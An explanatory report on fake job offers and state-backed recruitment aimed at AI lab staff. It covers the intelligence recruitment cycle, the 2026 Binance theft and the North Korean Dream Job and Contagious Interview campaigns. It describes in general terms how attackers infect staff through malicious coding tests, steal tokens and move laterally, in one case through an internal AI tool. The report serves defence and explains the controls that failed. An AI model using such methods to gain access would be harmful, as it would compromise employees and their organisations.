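# Fake job offers and state-sponsored recruitment of frontier AI lab staff: the known cases and the defences

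## Why a job offer can lead to a lab's secrets

A recruitment lure is a job, interview, consulting task or invitation offered to gain a person's help or access to their device. Intelligence services and state-backed hackers have used them against government officials, defence engineers and software developers. *Think before you link*, guidance from CPNI, then Britain's protective security agency, describes hostile actors who pose online as recruiters or talent agents, offer an attractive opportunity and try to gather as much information as they can.

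Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are obvious targets for fake job offers. They have know-how that a rival would otherwise need years and a lot of money to develop, and strangers often offer their staff work.

### What a lab holds

The best-known asset is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Whoever copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), the US research organisation, pointed out that a thief needs little else. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and both are old models now. A thief with the weights avoids that expense, along with the research and data collection behind it, and pays only for the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture (the model's structure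 before training), but may be able to infer it from the weights.

A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, which helps the defender because a lab can keep them in a few places and watch for bulk copying. But Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops, though she expected labs to confine them to data centres.

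Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, are harder to guard than model weights. They range from a method of cleaning training data to a change in a model's architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up to the work on weights, reports that these insights are hard to gather in one place, because the same training recipe may exist as code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads. Some insights take tens of thousands of lines of code to implement, while others fit into a few sentences, and an insight's value seems to have little connection to how hard it is to steal. Experts at the RAND workshop said that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call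 or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give a state one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can be applied to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. That gives a country short of advanced chips a strong reason to want the algorithms. But a training recipe is of limited use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, and some insights lose their value within weeks because other labs find them independently.

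Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that prove a user's or program's identity to a system. They matter mainly for the access they give. Since a lab's insights are stored across many systems, one employee's credentials may give access to several of them.

Staff also know things about each other that few people would consider secret, such as who works on what, who can reach which systems, and who is unhappy or thinking of leaving. In *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Randy Burkett names the internal telephone directory as the classic first thing to ask a prospective agent for. He also reproduces wartime advice from the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor, that recruiters will find most of their first recruits among existing informants and many of the rest through those informants. A junior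 employee who knows nothing about training methods can therefore still be useful to a recruiter by identifying the people who do.

### The two aims of a lure

Some lures aim to turn the person into a source, who then supplies information or help, knowingly or not. Others aim to infect the person's device, so that the attacker can use the owner's access without the owner disclosing anything.

In one hypothetical case, a consultancy contacts a researcher who works on an AI lab's training methods and offers to pay her for an hour's advice on where the industry is going. The first call covers only public matters, and she is paid promptly. Over the following months, the consultancy starts asking how her team divides its work and which approaches it has abandoned. She never copies a file, and she may never find out that the client is an intelligence service. In another, a recruiter at a start-up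 contacts an engineer who maintains the same lab's computing cluster. After a pleasant first interview, the engineer gets a coding exercise, which he opens on his work laptop. Malicious software in the exercise collects the credentials on the machine, and intruders use them to enter the lab's systems under his name, even though he told the recruiter nothing about his employer beyond what was on his CV.

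The two cases fall under different headings in RAND's catalogue of attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list social engineering, which means manipulating people into actions that let an attacker in, as one way of compromising credentials. The researcher's case belongs under human intelligence, alongside bribery and extortion. The specific term for it is elicitation, a seemingly innocent conversation that one party has planned to draw out information. The US Department of the Interior (2020) asks its employees to report any suspicious conversation because elicitation is hard to recognise. Both cases are insider threats in the broad sense, since the harm comes through a person with legitimate access.

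The two aims suit different kinds of secret. Model weights can take up terabytes, too much to pass on in conversation, so a thief needs access to the systems that store them or an insider willing to copy the files. An employee can explain a research insight just by talking. The two aims overlap, because an infected laptop may also hold research code and notes, and a real campaign usually combines several methods. For instance, a consultant might reveal in conversation whose laptop is worth infecting.

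Participants in the RAND workshop considered human intelligence operations the most pressing category of threat to algorithmic insights. They also judged social engineering feasible for even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, because it relies on defenders' mistakes and needs little technical skill. These are the opinions of twenty experts and don't show how often such attacks occur.

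In the reverse scheme, operatives apply for jobs at the target, as North Korean IT workers have done at Western companies using stolen identities.

### The recruitment cycle

Intelligence services have a standard procedure for turning a stranger into a source. Burkett describes the CIA's version, the agent recruitment cycle, in six steps:

1. **Spotting:** the officer identifies people who could supply what analysts or policymakers want to know.
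2. **Assessing:** the officer checks whether the person really has the right position and access, and begins to work out their motives, weaknesses and suitability.
3. **Developing:** the officer builds a relationship, continues the assessment and explores how the person responds to small requests.
4. **Recruiting:** the officer asks the person to cooperate.
5. **Handling:** the officer, now the person's handler, trains the source, sets tasks and collects the results.
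6. **Turnover or termination:** the source passes to another officer, or contact ends.

The Soviet procedure was similar. ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026) describes instructions to pick someone with useful access or future potential, get to know them, observe them, collect background information and deepen the relationship, all before openly trying to recruit them.

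A job offer makes the early steps of recruiting a source much easier. Candidates send in a CV that states their position and often hints at what they have access to. In an interview they explain what they work on, why they might leave and what they want to earn, and they expect to be asked. A small consulting contract then gives both sides a reason to keep talking, which is most of what a recruiter needs to develop a source.

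A job offer can also remove the fourth step of the classic cycle, when the officer makes a request that the person can refuse. A consultant who already answers a client's questions for money may never get such a request, because the client only has to ask slightly better questions each time. Lures that carry malicious software need even less of the cycle, since the attacker only has to find a person with the right access and keep up the pretence until that person opens the file.

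### Why people agree: MICE and RASCLS

The traditional account of why people spy is known as MICE, for money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego. Burkett illustrates each. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans from 1953 to support a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, a US defence analyst, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years out of conviction and took no salary. Coercion mostly means blackmail, and CIA training discourages it because people who cooperate under threat tend to be resentful and do the minimum. Ego covers flattery and also revenge, as when an officer is passed over for promotion.

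Money is the motive for spying with the most statistical support. In one study of Americans caught spying, 47 per cent of those active in the 32 years from 1947 gave money as their reason, as did 74 per cent of those exposed in the 1980s. Both figures rely on the reasons the spies chose to give, and both exclude spies who were never caught.

Burkett held that MICE explains spying only superficially. It encourages officers to focus on a person's weaknesses and to see sources as flawed people whom they must control, usually by paying or withholding money. An officer who treats a committed source as hired help may lose that commitment. MICE is also poor at explaining mixed loyalties to family, religion or nation, and while it can explain why someone starts spying, it does little to explain why they continue for years.

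His main example is Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985. Ames was close to bankruptcy and planned to sell information once, for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He told Ames that the KGB's only concern was his safety, and that it could not protect him without knowing who might be able to expose him. Ames then wrote down the names of almost every CIA source in the Soviet Union. He had gone to the embassy because of debt, but he wrote the list because Cherkashin had made protecting him something they were doing together.

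Burkett preferred RASCLS for such cases. Its six principles come from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's 1984 book *Influence*. Cialdini studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters get others to comply.

| Principle | What it means | Its use in recruitment, according to Burkett |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | People feel bound to return a favour | The officer helps with a small problem, such as a visa, and can later ask for something back |
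| Authority | People tend to comply with those who have standing | The officer appears as an official or a successful businessperson who can hire consultants and pay them well |
| Scarcity | An opportunity seems more valuable if it may disappear | The officer presents the offer as fleeting and presses for a quick decision |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act in line with what they have already said or done | A first piece of non-public information makes the next request easier to grant |
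| Liking | People warm to those who resemble and praise them | The officer finds shared interests and moves from acquaintance to confidant |
| Social proof | People in unfamiliar situations copy others | The officer mentions that other partners have done the same thing |

RASCLS fits job lures better than MICE does. MICE applies to people who have a motive to spy, and the researcher in the invented example has none. She has a pleasant client, a record of helpful answers and a fee she feels she should earn. The lure is hard for her to recognise because genuine employers behave in much the same way. They pay for lunch, set deadlines and mention the impressive people who have already joined.

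The evidence for RASCLS is weaker than Burkett suggests. He calls it "founded on empirical data", but the Cialdini experiments he describes concern everyday compliance, such as whether people accept a small request more readily after hearing a larger one. The principles plausibly explain the Ames and Popov cases, but only in hindsight. Burkett does not compare officers who used the principles with officers who did not.

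### Why AI staff are easy to approach

Finding potential recruits takes little effort in this field. Research papers list their authors, and a professional profile often adds the employer, team and previous jobs. The Security Institute, a British professional body, published a warning that hostile actors can easily research a person's interests and professional connections on social media. It also reported that more than 10,000 UK nationals were approached through such channels in a single year. That figure covers all of business and society, and AI staff are presumably a small part of it.

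Researchers also like to talk about their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the field values openness, so a technical question from a stranger looks like ordinary professional interest, and that conferences and the dinners around them give strangers many chances to ask. Staff may not know which details their employer considers secret and which it would publish. Remote work makes it harder to check an odd message with the colleague who seems to have sent it, because the two no longer sit together.

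Normal hiring practices can also make a fake job offer harder to recognise. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume of Anthropic recalls posting on Twitter in late 2023 to ask engineers to email the company. More promising people replied than the usual interviews could handle, so he designed a take-home coding test that candidates complete alone in their own editor, at first within four hours and later within two. More than 1,000 people have taken it, and dozens of them now work at the company. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* treats take-home assessments as an ordinary stage for applicants. The company's job adverts also describe the work in detail. In one for a research engineer, Anthropic explains that the evaluation platform the person will build directly influences decisions about training. These practices are not careless,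 but they mean that an engineer who receives an unexpected message, a detailed job description and some code to run at home has seen nothing unusual for the industry.

Labs compete hard for a small number of specialists and pay them well, so a fee or salary that would make a civil servant suspicious may seem normal to an AI researcher.

Many people outside the labs also have useful knowledge. Academics, staff of safety non-profits and independent evaluators talk to lab employees, and some see models or results before publication. They often work on personal laptops, and many have no security team to ask about a strange offer. *Think before you link*, a briefing pack from NPSA (CPNI's successor), includes among the targets people in the private sector and academia who have even indirect access to commercially sensitive technology or research. A lab can close former employees' accounts on the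 day they leave, but they still remember how its models work, and some may not realise that this knowledge is a trade secret.

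## The 2026 Binance theft: from a fake interview to the signing system

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion in digital coins from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. It could be the largest financial theft ever, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters story republished by AsiaOne. It is also the best-documented case of attackers using a fake job interview to reach a company's most closely guarded system.

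Most of what the public knows comes from Binance's own preliminary report, posted on X on 3 November, five days after the theft. According to a summary by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı*, the findings still have to go through an independent review, and Binance withheld some technical details so that others could not use them to plan new attacks. The order of events is therefore clearer than how each step was carried out.

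A coin is an entry on a public ledger, and anyone with the matching private key, a secret number, can sign a transfer to move it. Exchanges keep some of their coins in hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw at any hour. A signing service signs those withdrawals automatically, on instructions from other software that has permission to send them.

The thieves seem to have taken the money without needing Binance's keys. In its first statement, *Security Incident Update*, dated 30 October, Binance said it had found no evidence of a key leak. It said an attacker had gained access to a service container, a packaged program running on the company's servers, and submitted withdrawals through it.

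### June: an infection that Binance caught

The campaign's first known victim worked on the wallet DevOps team, which installs and runs the software behind Binance's wallets, and he never spoke to a recruiter. According to Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews and a malicious*, he searched online for a popular AI coding tool in June and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, which developers use to install other software on Macs. AsiaOne cites a person familiar with the incident who said the tampered copy appeared in an advertisement above the real one in the search results.

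Binance noticed the unusual activity, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. This was a competent response to an infected laptop, but the attackers had already gathered information about the engineer's responsibilities and colleagues, as Constantin reported in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

The obvious failure was that a wallet engineer could install software from an advertised link. The follow-up also left a gap, because the June measures listed in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) all deal with the machine and its credentials, while the attackers had also learned who runs the company's wallets. A company can replace a password in minutes, but it can't take back that knowledge. It can warn the people who run its wallets, watch their computers more closely and reduce what each of them can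 do alone. The internal telephone directory, which Burkett gives as the classic first request to a new source, would have provided much the same information, but these attackers got it without asking anyone.

### September: the interview and the assignment

In September, someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company contacted another Binance software engineer through a genuine job platform. The engineer was looking for a new job, and his profile showed where he worked.

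The first interview was with a supposed HR representative, who shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Binance believes this was meant to build trust. Constantin also mentions a video call with the supposed chief executive. The second interview took place in a popular chat app, and near the end the interviewer told the engineer to download an "assignment" onto his work computer. The malicious code in it ran while he was setting up the project, so the attackers could get in without him starting the exercise.

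A software engineer would find little odd in this sequence, since it resembled a genuine hiring process. The approach also relied on two of the principles that Burkett borrowed from Cialdini. The photos made the interviewer likeable, and the director and chief executive lent authority. Only the instruction to use a work computer might have stood out, since a genuine employer has no reason to want its test taken on a competitor's laptop.

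Binance could not screen a conversation on an outside platform, but it could control what happened when a stranger's code arrived on a company machine. Its security software did not flag the malware, which Binance described as "zero-day", a label for attacks that defenders have not seen before. Products that look for known threats are weak against such attacks. It is safer for developers to open unfamiliar code on a separate machine with no credentials and no connection to internal systems. Muncaster mentions no such arrangement at Binance.

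Monitoring failed too. At least 20 days passed between the download and the attackers' next recorded move, and in that time nobody at Binance seems to have noticed that an outsider was using the engineer's computer.

### 20 October: through the internal AI tool

In lateral movement, an intruder spreads from the first compromised machine to others in the same organisation. The Binance attackers did this on 20 October, when they used an internal AI tool to take over two colleagues' machines from the job-seeking engineer's computer. One colleague was the DevOps engineer from June, whose replacement laptop the attackers now controlled as well. The other was a software engineer who worked on the wallet side.

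The job-seeker probably had no access to the wallets himself, which would explain why the attackers needed this step. Binance's report describes him only as a software engineer, while it calls both colleagues wallet engineers. The attackers would have known from the June information whose computers to target once they were inside.

How the tool gave them control of other people's machines is not public. In general, an internal AI tool becomes useful when a company connects it to systems such as code, documents, chat and servers, and lets it carry out tasks there. Each connection needs a permission, and the permissions of a tool shared by many employees may together cover far more than any one of them could reach alone. An intruder who can use one employee's account, or alter what the tool delivers to others, may gain part of that wider access. Older software for managing a company's computers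 remotely carries the same risk, but security teams have had decades to learn to restrict it. AI tools are newer, and an odd request to one can be hard to tell from an engineer's ordinary work.

The attackers used the AI tool as a route. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) points out that Binance's report does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out any part of the theft.

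On 20 October, the tool had no internal boundary to stop an engineer without wallet duties from affecting a wallet engineer's computer. It should have blocked this no matter who was using the first engineer's computer. Binance later rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which is indirect evidence that those controls were at fault.

The attackers then found a token on the DevOps engineer's computer that let its holder deploy containers, which means putting new programs on Binance's servers. Binance had changed his credentials in June, so this was presumably a newer token. The familiar control that failed here is to make any credential that can change a critical system expire quickly or work only with a second person's approval, so that a copy stolen from a laptop is of little use.

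### 29 October: four minutes and four hours

The attackers controlled both wallet engineers' machines for nine days. Then, between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, they logged on to the wallet software engineer's computer, used the credentials stolen from the DevOps engineer, deployed a container and ran a malicious script against the signing service. They needed one engineer's computer and the other's permissions. If Binance was relying on that separation for protection, it stopped working once the attackers controlled both machines.

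The transfers began at 20:05 UTC. By 20:09, five hot wallets had sent 233.46 million XRP, a widely traded cryptocurrency, to an address the attackers controlled. The attackers also took about 970,500 SOL and 44.2 million OP (the coins of the Solana and Optimism networks), and some bitcoin.

Binance began investigating after an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but this did not stop all of the transfers. According to AsiaOne, the attackers had used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and Binance had to build new procedures before it could revoke the authorisations. The last unauthorised transfer went out at 23:56, almost four hours after the first.

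Binance lacked two controls on the day. Its signing service did not hold transfers of this size until a person confirmed them, even though the order came from a newly deployed program and would have emptied wallets within minutes. The lack of a hold explains the four minutes. Customers expect quick withdrawals, but a threshold far above normal traffic would delay few of them. Binance also had no ready procedure for cancelling the authorisations, which explains the four hours.

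On 30 October Binance put the frozen assets at about $3 billion. By 3 November it put the amount frozen or intercepted at $2.85 billion, about 45 per cent of the total. Makhana Mornings notes that the figure depends on market prices and further reconciliation, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that money was lost. Frozen assets also still have to be returned. Binance promised to cover all customer losses from its emergency fund and its own money, but customers were nervous, and IBTimes UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack, but Says Customer Outflows Are* (2026) put net withdrawals after the theft at $4.72 billion. On 26 November the exchange said it had restored cryptocurrency withdrawals, apart from outages on a few networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident*.

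### Who did it

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group, but North Korea denied it. Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin reports the evidence behind the FBI's assessment, so an outsider can't check it.

The method fits the FBI's attribution. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm DTEX, told Reuters that experts and officials had warned for years about North Korean and other hackers using fake interviews to reach employees. But a well-known method is weak evidence of who used it, because other groups can copy it. The FBI presumably has better evidence, such as traces of the attackers' servers or the path of the coins. Who the attackers were matters little to a company deciding what to fix, because the same controls failed either way.

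Binance also said that it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. To Barnhart, this showed that the company was "just getting barraged". The number is a poor measure of how good Binance's defences were, because a "threat" could be anything from a suspicious message to an infected laptop. Detection alone may also not be enough. Binance caught and dealt with the June infection, but the attackers still came away with something they could use.

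### What Binance changed

Binance rebuilt the affected wallet system and the AI tool, replaced the affected devices, and retired the engineers' credentials and tokens. It also strengthened risk controls on its wallet services, extended security scans across employees' devices, and improved the software that looks for unusual behaviour. Its longer-term plans include a security research fund, more spending on AI-enabled detection, and joint projects with leading AI companies.

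These measures match the October half of the attack well. The attackers moved through the AI tool, relied on a token and ended at the signing service, and Binance has reworked all three. The measures match the events of June and September less closely. Scans and behaviour monitoring may catch the next malicious download sooner, but only once it is on the laptop. Muncaster lists no new limit on what engineers may run, and nothing to help an employee decide whether a coding test is safe to open. Some such measures may be among the details Binance is withholding.

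### What went wrong: the competing diagnoses

One candidate for the main fault is Binance's internal AI tool. It was the least familiar step in the attack, since tampered downloads, fake interviews and stolen tokens were all familiar before 2026. It is also the only known link between the job-seeker's laptop and the wallet engineers, so the theft as it happened depended on it. The attackers might still have succeeded without the tool, because they had weeks on a trusted employee's computer and knew whom they wanted to reach. They could have written to the wallet engineers from his accounts, for example, or looked for a weakness in another shared system, though those routes might have been slower and easier to notice. Until Binance or its reviewers explain how the tool gave access to other machines, outsiders can't tell how much easier it made the attack.

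Tyler Reguly, who works on security research at the software company Fortra, told Muncaster that the fault lay with the controls on work laptops. He argued that employees will interview on company time, and that companies should plan for this by controlling what people can download and run, and what permissions they have. There is good evidence for this, since both initial infections came from downloads onto company computers. They happened three months apart, and the first should have been a warning.

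Reguly concedes that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down without disrupting their work. Developers install packages and run other people's code all day, so a rule strict enough to block the fake assignment would also block a good deal of real work, and engineers tend to find ways around such rules. His point about permissions is more practical than his point about downloads, because a company can let its engineers run almost anything on a machine that has access to very little.

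Human Resources Director's *Fake job interview behind US$6.3bn Binance heist puts hiring on notice* (2026) presents the case as a lesson in recruitment fraud for HR leaders. This view has some merit. The message worked because the engineer wanted a new job, and someone who is quietly looking can't easily ask his employer's security team whether an interviewer is genuine without risking an awkward talk with his manager.

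But job hunting explains only how the attackers got into one laptop. It played no part in June, and it doesn't explain why an ordinary engineer's computer gave them a route to the wallets. It is also the hardest part of the attack for an employer to change. Someone in a large company is always looking for another job, and managers who discourage it will mostly make people hide it better. Security staff do better to assume that an engineer will open a fake coding test sooner or later, and to make sure that it does little damage.

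The permissions argument therefore has the most support, and it also covers the worry about the AI tool. The AI tool could reach the wallet engineers' machines, the token allowed its holder to place programs on the servers, and the signing service accepted what those programs sent. A limit at any of these points might have confined the damage from the September infection to one engineer's laptop.

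### What carries over to an AI lab

According to AsiaOne's source, only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets, a restriction that security advisers commonly recommend. A lab that restricts access to its model weights does much the same, which leaves attackers fewer people to deceive. But it also makes each of those people more valuable to an attacker and the list of targets shorter. The attackers had much of that list at Binance by June. At a lab, attackers might compile part of it from published papers and professional profiles. Restricting access protects an asset only if the people who keep their access are also hard to reach from their colleagues' machines.

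Internal AI tools deserve at least as much attention at a lab as at an exchange, because labs build such tools, use them for their own research and have good reason to connect them to code and computing clusters. For each tool, a lab can ask what an intruder could do with it from the account of its least privileged user. At Binance, an intruder with such an account could use an internal AI tool to take over the machine of someone who could deploy programs next to the wallets.

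The servers that run a lab's models also play a role similar to that of Binance's signing service. Binance's keys apparently never leaked, because the attackers could send commands to a system that was allowed to use them. A lab may encrypt its stored weights, but the programs that run a model have to load them. Permission to install new programs on those servers is therefore almost as sensitive as permission to access the stored weights directly, and an engineer who has it may not think of it as access to the weights.

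A thief seeking algorithmic insights might not need the October steps, because those insights may sit on a researcher's own laptop. If the job-seeking engineer had worked at a lab, the thief could have obtained something valuable from the September download alone.

The comparison is weaker on speed. Moving coins takes only a short message to a ledger, and a thief can spend or exchange them as soon as they arrive. Copying out a model's weights takes longer. Moving one terabyte in the four minutes that the XRP transfers took would require a steady connection of about 33 gigabits per second, which should be conspicuous on a well-monitored network. The thief then needs suitable chips to run the model. A lab should therefore have more time to react than Binance had, but the extra time helps only if somebody is watching, and at Binance the attackers controlled the wallet engineers' machines for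 nine days.

A lab would find it harder to recover from a theft than Binance did. Binance learned of its loss within hours because coins were missing from its wallets. It could trace them on a public ledger, get almost half of them frozen, and promise to repay its customers. Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so a lab may not notice the theft, and it can't freeze the copy if it does.

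## North Korean job lures for defence engineers and software developers

Hackers were using job offers to get inside companies years before the Binance theft. Analysts attribute most of the known cases to North Korea and sort them into two campaigns. In Operation Dream Job, hackers pose as recruiters from well-known firms and approach aerospace and defence workers, usually to steal technical secrets. In Contagious Interview, they pose as employers and give software developers technical tests that infect their computers, mostly to steal cryptocurrency.

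Analysts usually link both campaigns to the Lazarus Group, a North Korean state hacking group that has been active since at least 2009 and reportedly carried out the destructive 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The *Lazarus Group* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking groups, attributes the group to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency. Lazarus both spies and steals, and its job offers can serve either purpose.

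### Operation Dream Job

Between September and December 2019, employees of aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East received job offers from fake LinkedIn accounts. The senders claimed to work in HR at Collins Aerospace or General Dynamics, two large American companies in the same industry. ESET, a Slovak security company, investigated with two of the affected European companies and published the results on its research site, WeLiveSecurity (2020).

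The attackers chose employees of particular companies and wrote to them directly. When someone showed interest, the attackers sent a file that appeared to contain details of the job. The file opened a document about salaries and, in the background, gave the attackers initial access to the employer's network.

ESET concluded that the main aim was espionage. The attackers copied data out, but the investigators could not determine which files they wanted. The job titles of the people they approached suggest an interest in technical and business information. In one case the attackers also attempted fraud. They found an unpaid invoice in a victim's email and, writing from a similar-looking address, pressed the customer to pay it into the attackers' bank account. The attackers had worked hard to stay hidden, but the customer questioned the amount and eventually wrote to the victim's real address,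 which alerted the company.

ESET found hints of a link to Lazarus but no strong evidence of who the attackers were. Analysts later counted the attacks as part of Operation Dream Job, their name for Lazarus campaigns that rely on offers of prestigious jobs.

In 2022, according to ESET's *North Korea-linked Lazarus impersonates Meta on LinkedIn to attack an aerospace company*, someone posing as a Meta recruiter contacted an employee of an aerospace company in Spain. The supposed recruiter sent two coding challenges as part of the hiring process, and the employee downloaded and ran them on a company device. The attackers approached several people at the company. ESET reconstructed the attack with the company's help and announced it in 2023. It again said the aim was espionage, and this time attributed the operation to Lazarus.

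The Spanish case resembles what happened at Binance more closely than the 2019 attacks do. The lure was a test that the candidate had to run instead of a document about a job, and an employee again ran it on a work computer. The recruiter also claimed to be from Meta rather than an aerospace company. A recruiter from a technology firm can ask for a coding test without seeming odd, and can plausibly write to engineers in almost any industry.

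ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes a later wave of successive attacks on three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Lazarus Group's Operation DreamJob Targets European Defense Firms* identifies the companies as a metal engineering firm, a maker of aircraft components and a defence contractor, and dates the detection to March 2025. ESET believes the attackers "almost certainly" got in by deceiving employees, though this is less certain than in the Spanish case. In a typical Dream Job attack, the target receives a job description and a tampered program for reading it. The malware at the three companies gave the attackers full control of the infected computers.

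The suspected aim was to steal designs and manufacturing know-how, at least partly for drones. The evidence is circumstantial but fairly specific. One of the malicious files contained a reference to drones. One of the companies helps make at least two drone models that Ukraine uses, and is also part of the supply chain for advanced single-rotor drones, a type that North Korea is developing. North Korean soldiers were in Russia at the time and may have encountered such drones at the front.

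The main piece of malware first appeared in October 2022, in an attack that used an Airbus-themed job offer. ESET detected it in 2023 at an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company and a British industrial automation company, and in September 2025 at an Italian aerospace company. Peter Kálnai, the ESET researcher who analysed the drone attacks, noted that Lazarus had kept to much the same method for nearly three years. Publicity evidently does not stop such lures. ESET had warned about fake LinkedIn recruiters in 2020, but most of the engineers Lazarus contacted afterwards had probably never read a security company's blog.

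It is unclear what North Korea gained from any of these operations. ESET can study the malware and sometimes how it arrived, but the companies know best what was on the infected machines, and a defence supplier has little reason to publish that.

### Contagious Interview

Security researchers first documented the Contagious Interview campaign in late 2023. The hackers invent an employer or use the name of a real one, advertise jobs and interview the people who respond. They often set up a LinkedIn page for the company to make it look credible, according to Sophos' *NICKEL ALLEY strategy*. The hiring process includes a test for the candidate.

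*Contagious Interview* (Milenkoski, Madabushi and Kinion, 2025) describes one common version of the lure. The candidate follows an invitation to a website, starts a skills assessment and sees an error message, for example about the camera. By following the instructions for fixing the error, the candidate installs malware. In other versions the malware is in the code the candidate has to work on, as it was at Binance.

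Some of the fake employers are legally registered companies. According to Reuters' *North Korean cyber spies created U.S. firms to dupe crypto developers* (2025), the hackers used fake names and addresses to register Blocknovas LLC in New Mexico and Softglide LLC in New York. A third business, Angeloper Agency, does not appear to be registered in the US. Silent Push, the American security firm that uncovered the three businesses, confirmed several victims of Blocknovas, by far the most active of the three. The hackers' malware could steal developers' cryptocurrency and also collected passwords and other credentials that could be used against legitimate businesses. In April 2025 the FBI seized the Blocknovas website and posted a notice there blaming North Korean hackers.

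A candidate who looked up Blocknovas in the state register would have found a real legal entity. New Mexico's secretary of state's office told Reuters that the filing complied with state law and that the office had no way of knowing about the company's link to North Korea. The address would have been a better clue, because Google Maps shows what appears to be an empty lot there. Softglide's registration led to a small tax office in Buffalo. Most candidates would not check either address, and it is not unusual for a small start-up to be registered at an accountant's office.

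The campaign operates on a much larger scale than Dream Job. Milenkoski and colleagues found log files that the hackers had left exposed on their own servers. The logs listed more than 230 people who had responded to the lures between mid-January and the end of March 2025, or about 20 a week. Most worked with cryptocurrency, many of them in marketing and finance. They had applied for posts such as portfolio manager or senior product manager at companies the hackers were impersonating, including Robinhood and eToro. The campaign therefore targets people in other roles as well as developers, who are its best-known victims.

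North Korea sets its hacking teams annual revenue targets and expects them to fund themselves. The hackers read what security researchers publish about them, but they made only small, scattered changes to hide their websites, and quickly replaced any that a provider took down. Milenkoski and colleagues think these pressures explain this behaviour, because team members may compete with each other and so have more reason to protect their own sites than to help with a common defence. This is informed speculation, since nobody outside North Korea can see how the teams work. Another possible reason is that replacing a website is cheap.

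### The freelancers who ran the interviews

North Korean hackers who run fake job interviews may not pass for US-based managers on a video call. In 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, showed that one Contagious Interview team had solved this problem by hiring freelancers in the Philippines, Nigeria, Colombia and Bangladesh, who did not know whom they were working for. The freelancers interviewed candidates by video, tracked applications, talked to each other on an internal Slack and answered questions from applicants who had become suspicious. One man, whose day job was with the government of Bangladesh, seems to have been assigned to obtain LinkedIn profiles for the operation.

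The hackers paid in cryptocurrency, supplied scripts and coached the freelancers on how to seem more professional. The boss used several names, wrote stilted English and never appeared on a call.

Indicator's reporter applied for a software engineering job and got a Zoom interview with two men, despite having no engineering experience and a LinkedIn profile that described a journalist. One of the men asked about the reporter's background and said a live coding exercise would follow. During the exercise, the malware would begin copying a real candidate's passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The operation used a series of company names, including Genusix Labs and Keras Labs, and also impersonated Kuru Labs, a real cryptocurrency company.

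The freelancers make the lure harder to recognise because they believe in the company, so they can reassure a doubtful candidate more convincingly than someone who knows the job is fake. Hiring them is also a risk for the hackers, because each freelancer is a potential witness. Indicator spoke to six of them and obtained screenshots, documents, code and payment addresses. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel who examined the material, told Indicator he would not have expected a full interview process to infect more people. The hackers presumably think it does, since they keep paying for it, but no figures are public.

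### Where the campaigns differ

Dream Job operators choose a company that has something North Korea wants and then look for people who work there, so a defence engineer who ignores every job advertisement can still hear from a recruiter. Contagious Interview operators target a line of work instead and accept almost anyone who applies, even a journalist who can't code.

The campaigns also differ in how long their operators need to stay hidden. Dream Job's operators benefit from remaining in a company's network unnoticed, because the company keeps producing new designs and documents. Contagious Interview's operators have no need to return once they have emptied a cryptocurrency wallet, so losing a website or persona matters less to them than to Dream Job's operators.

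The difference in aim is real but less clear. The Dream Job hackers of 2019 tried to divert a payment, and Milenkoski and colleagues include intelligence collection among the purposes of Contagious Interview. Some thefts also combine the two styles, because hackers who want money will prepare as carefully as spies when the sum is large enough. The Binance hackers spent months preparing and used a coding test on an employee of a company they had chosen. Indicator mentions a similar case at Drift, a cryptocurrency company from which North Korean hackers stole nearly $300 million. Over several months, they sent people to a conference in person and built professional profiles that could withstand a business partner's checks.

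Either campaign could target an AI lab's staff. An intelligence service that wants model weights or training methods would probably choose its targets the way Dream Job does. But a lab's engineers are also software developers, and some own cryptocurrency. A thief who wants only their coins may find the employer's credentials on the same laptop, and could then use them or pass them to colleagues with other interests.

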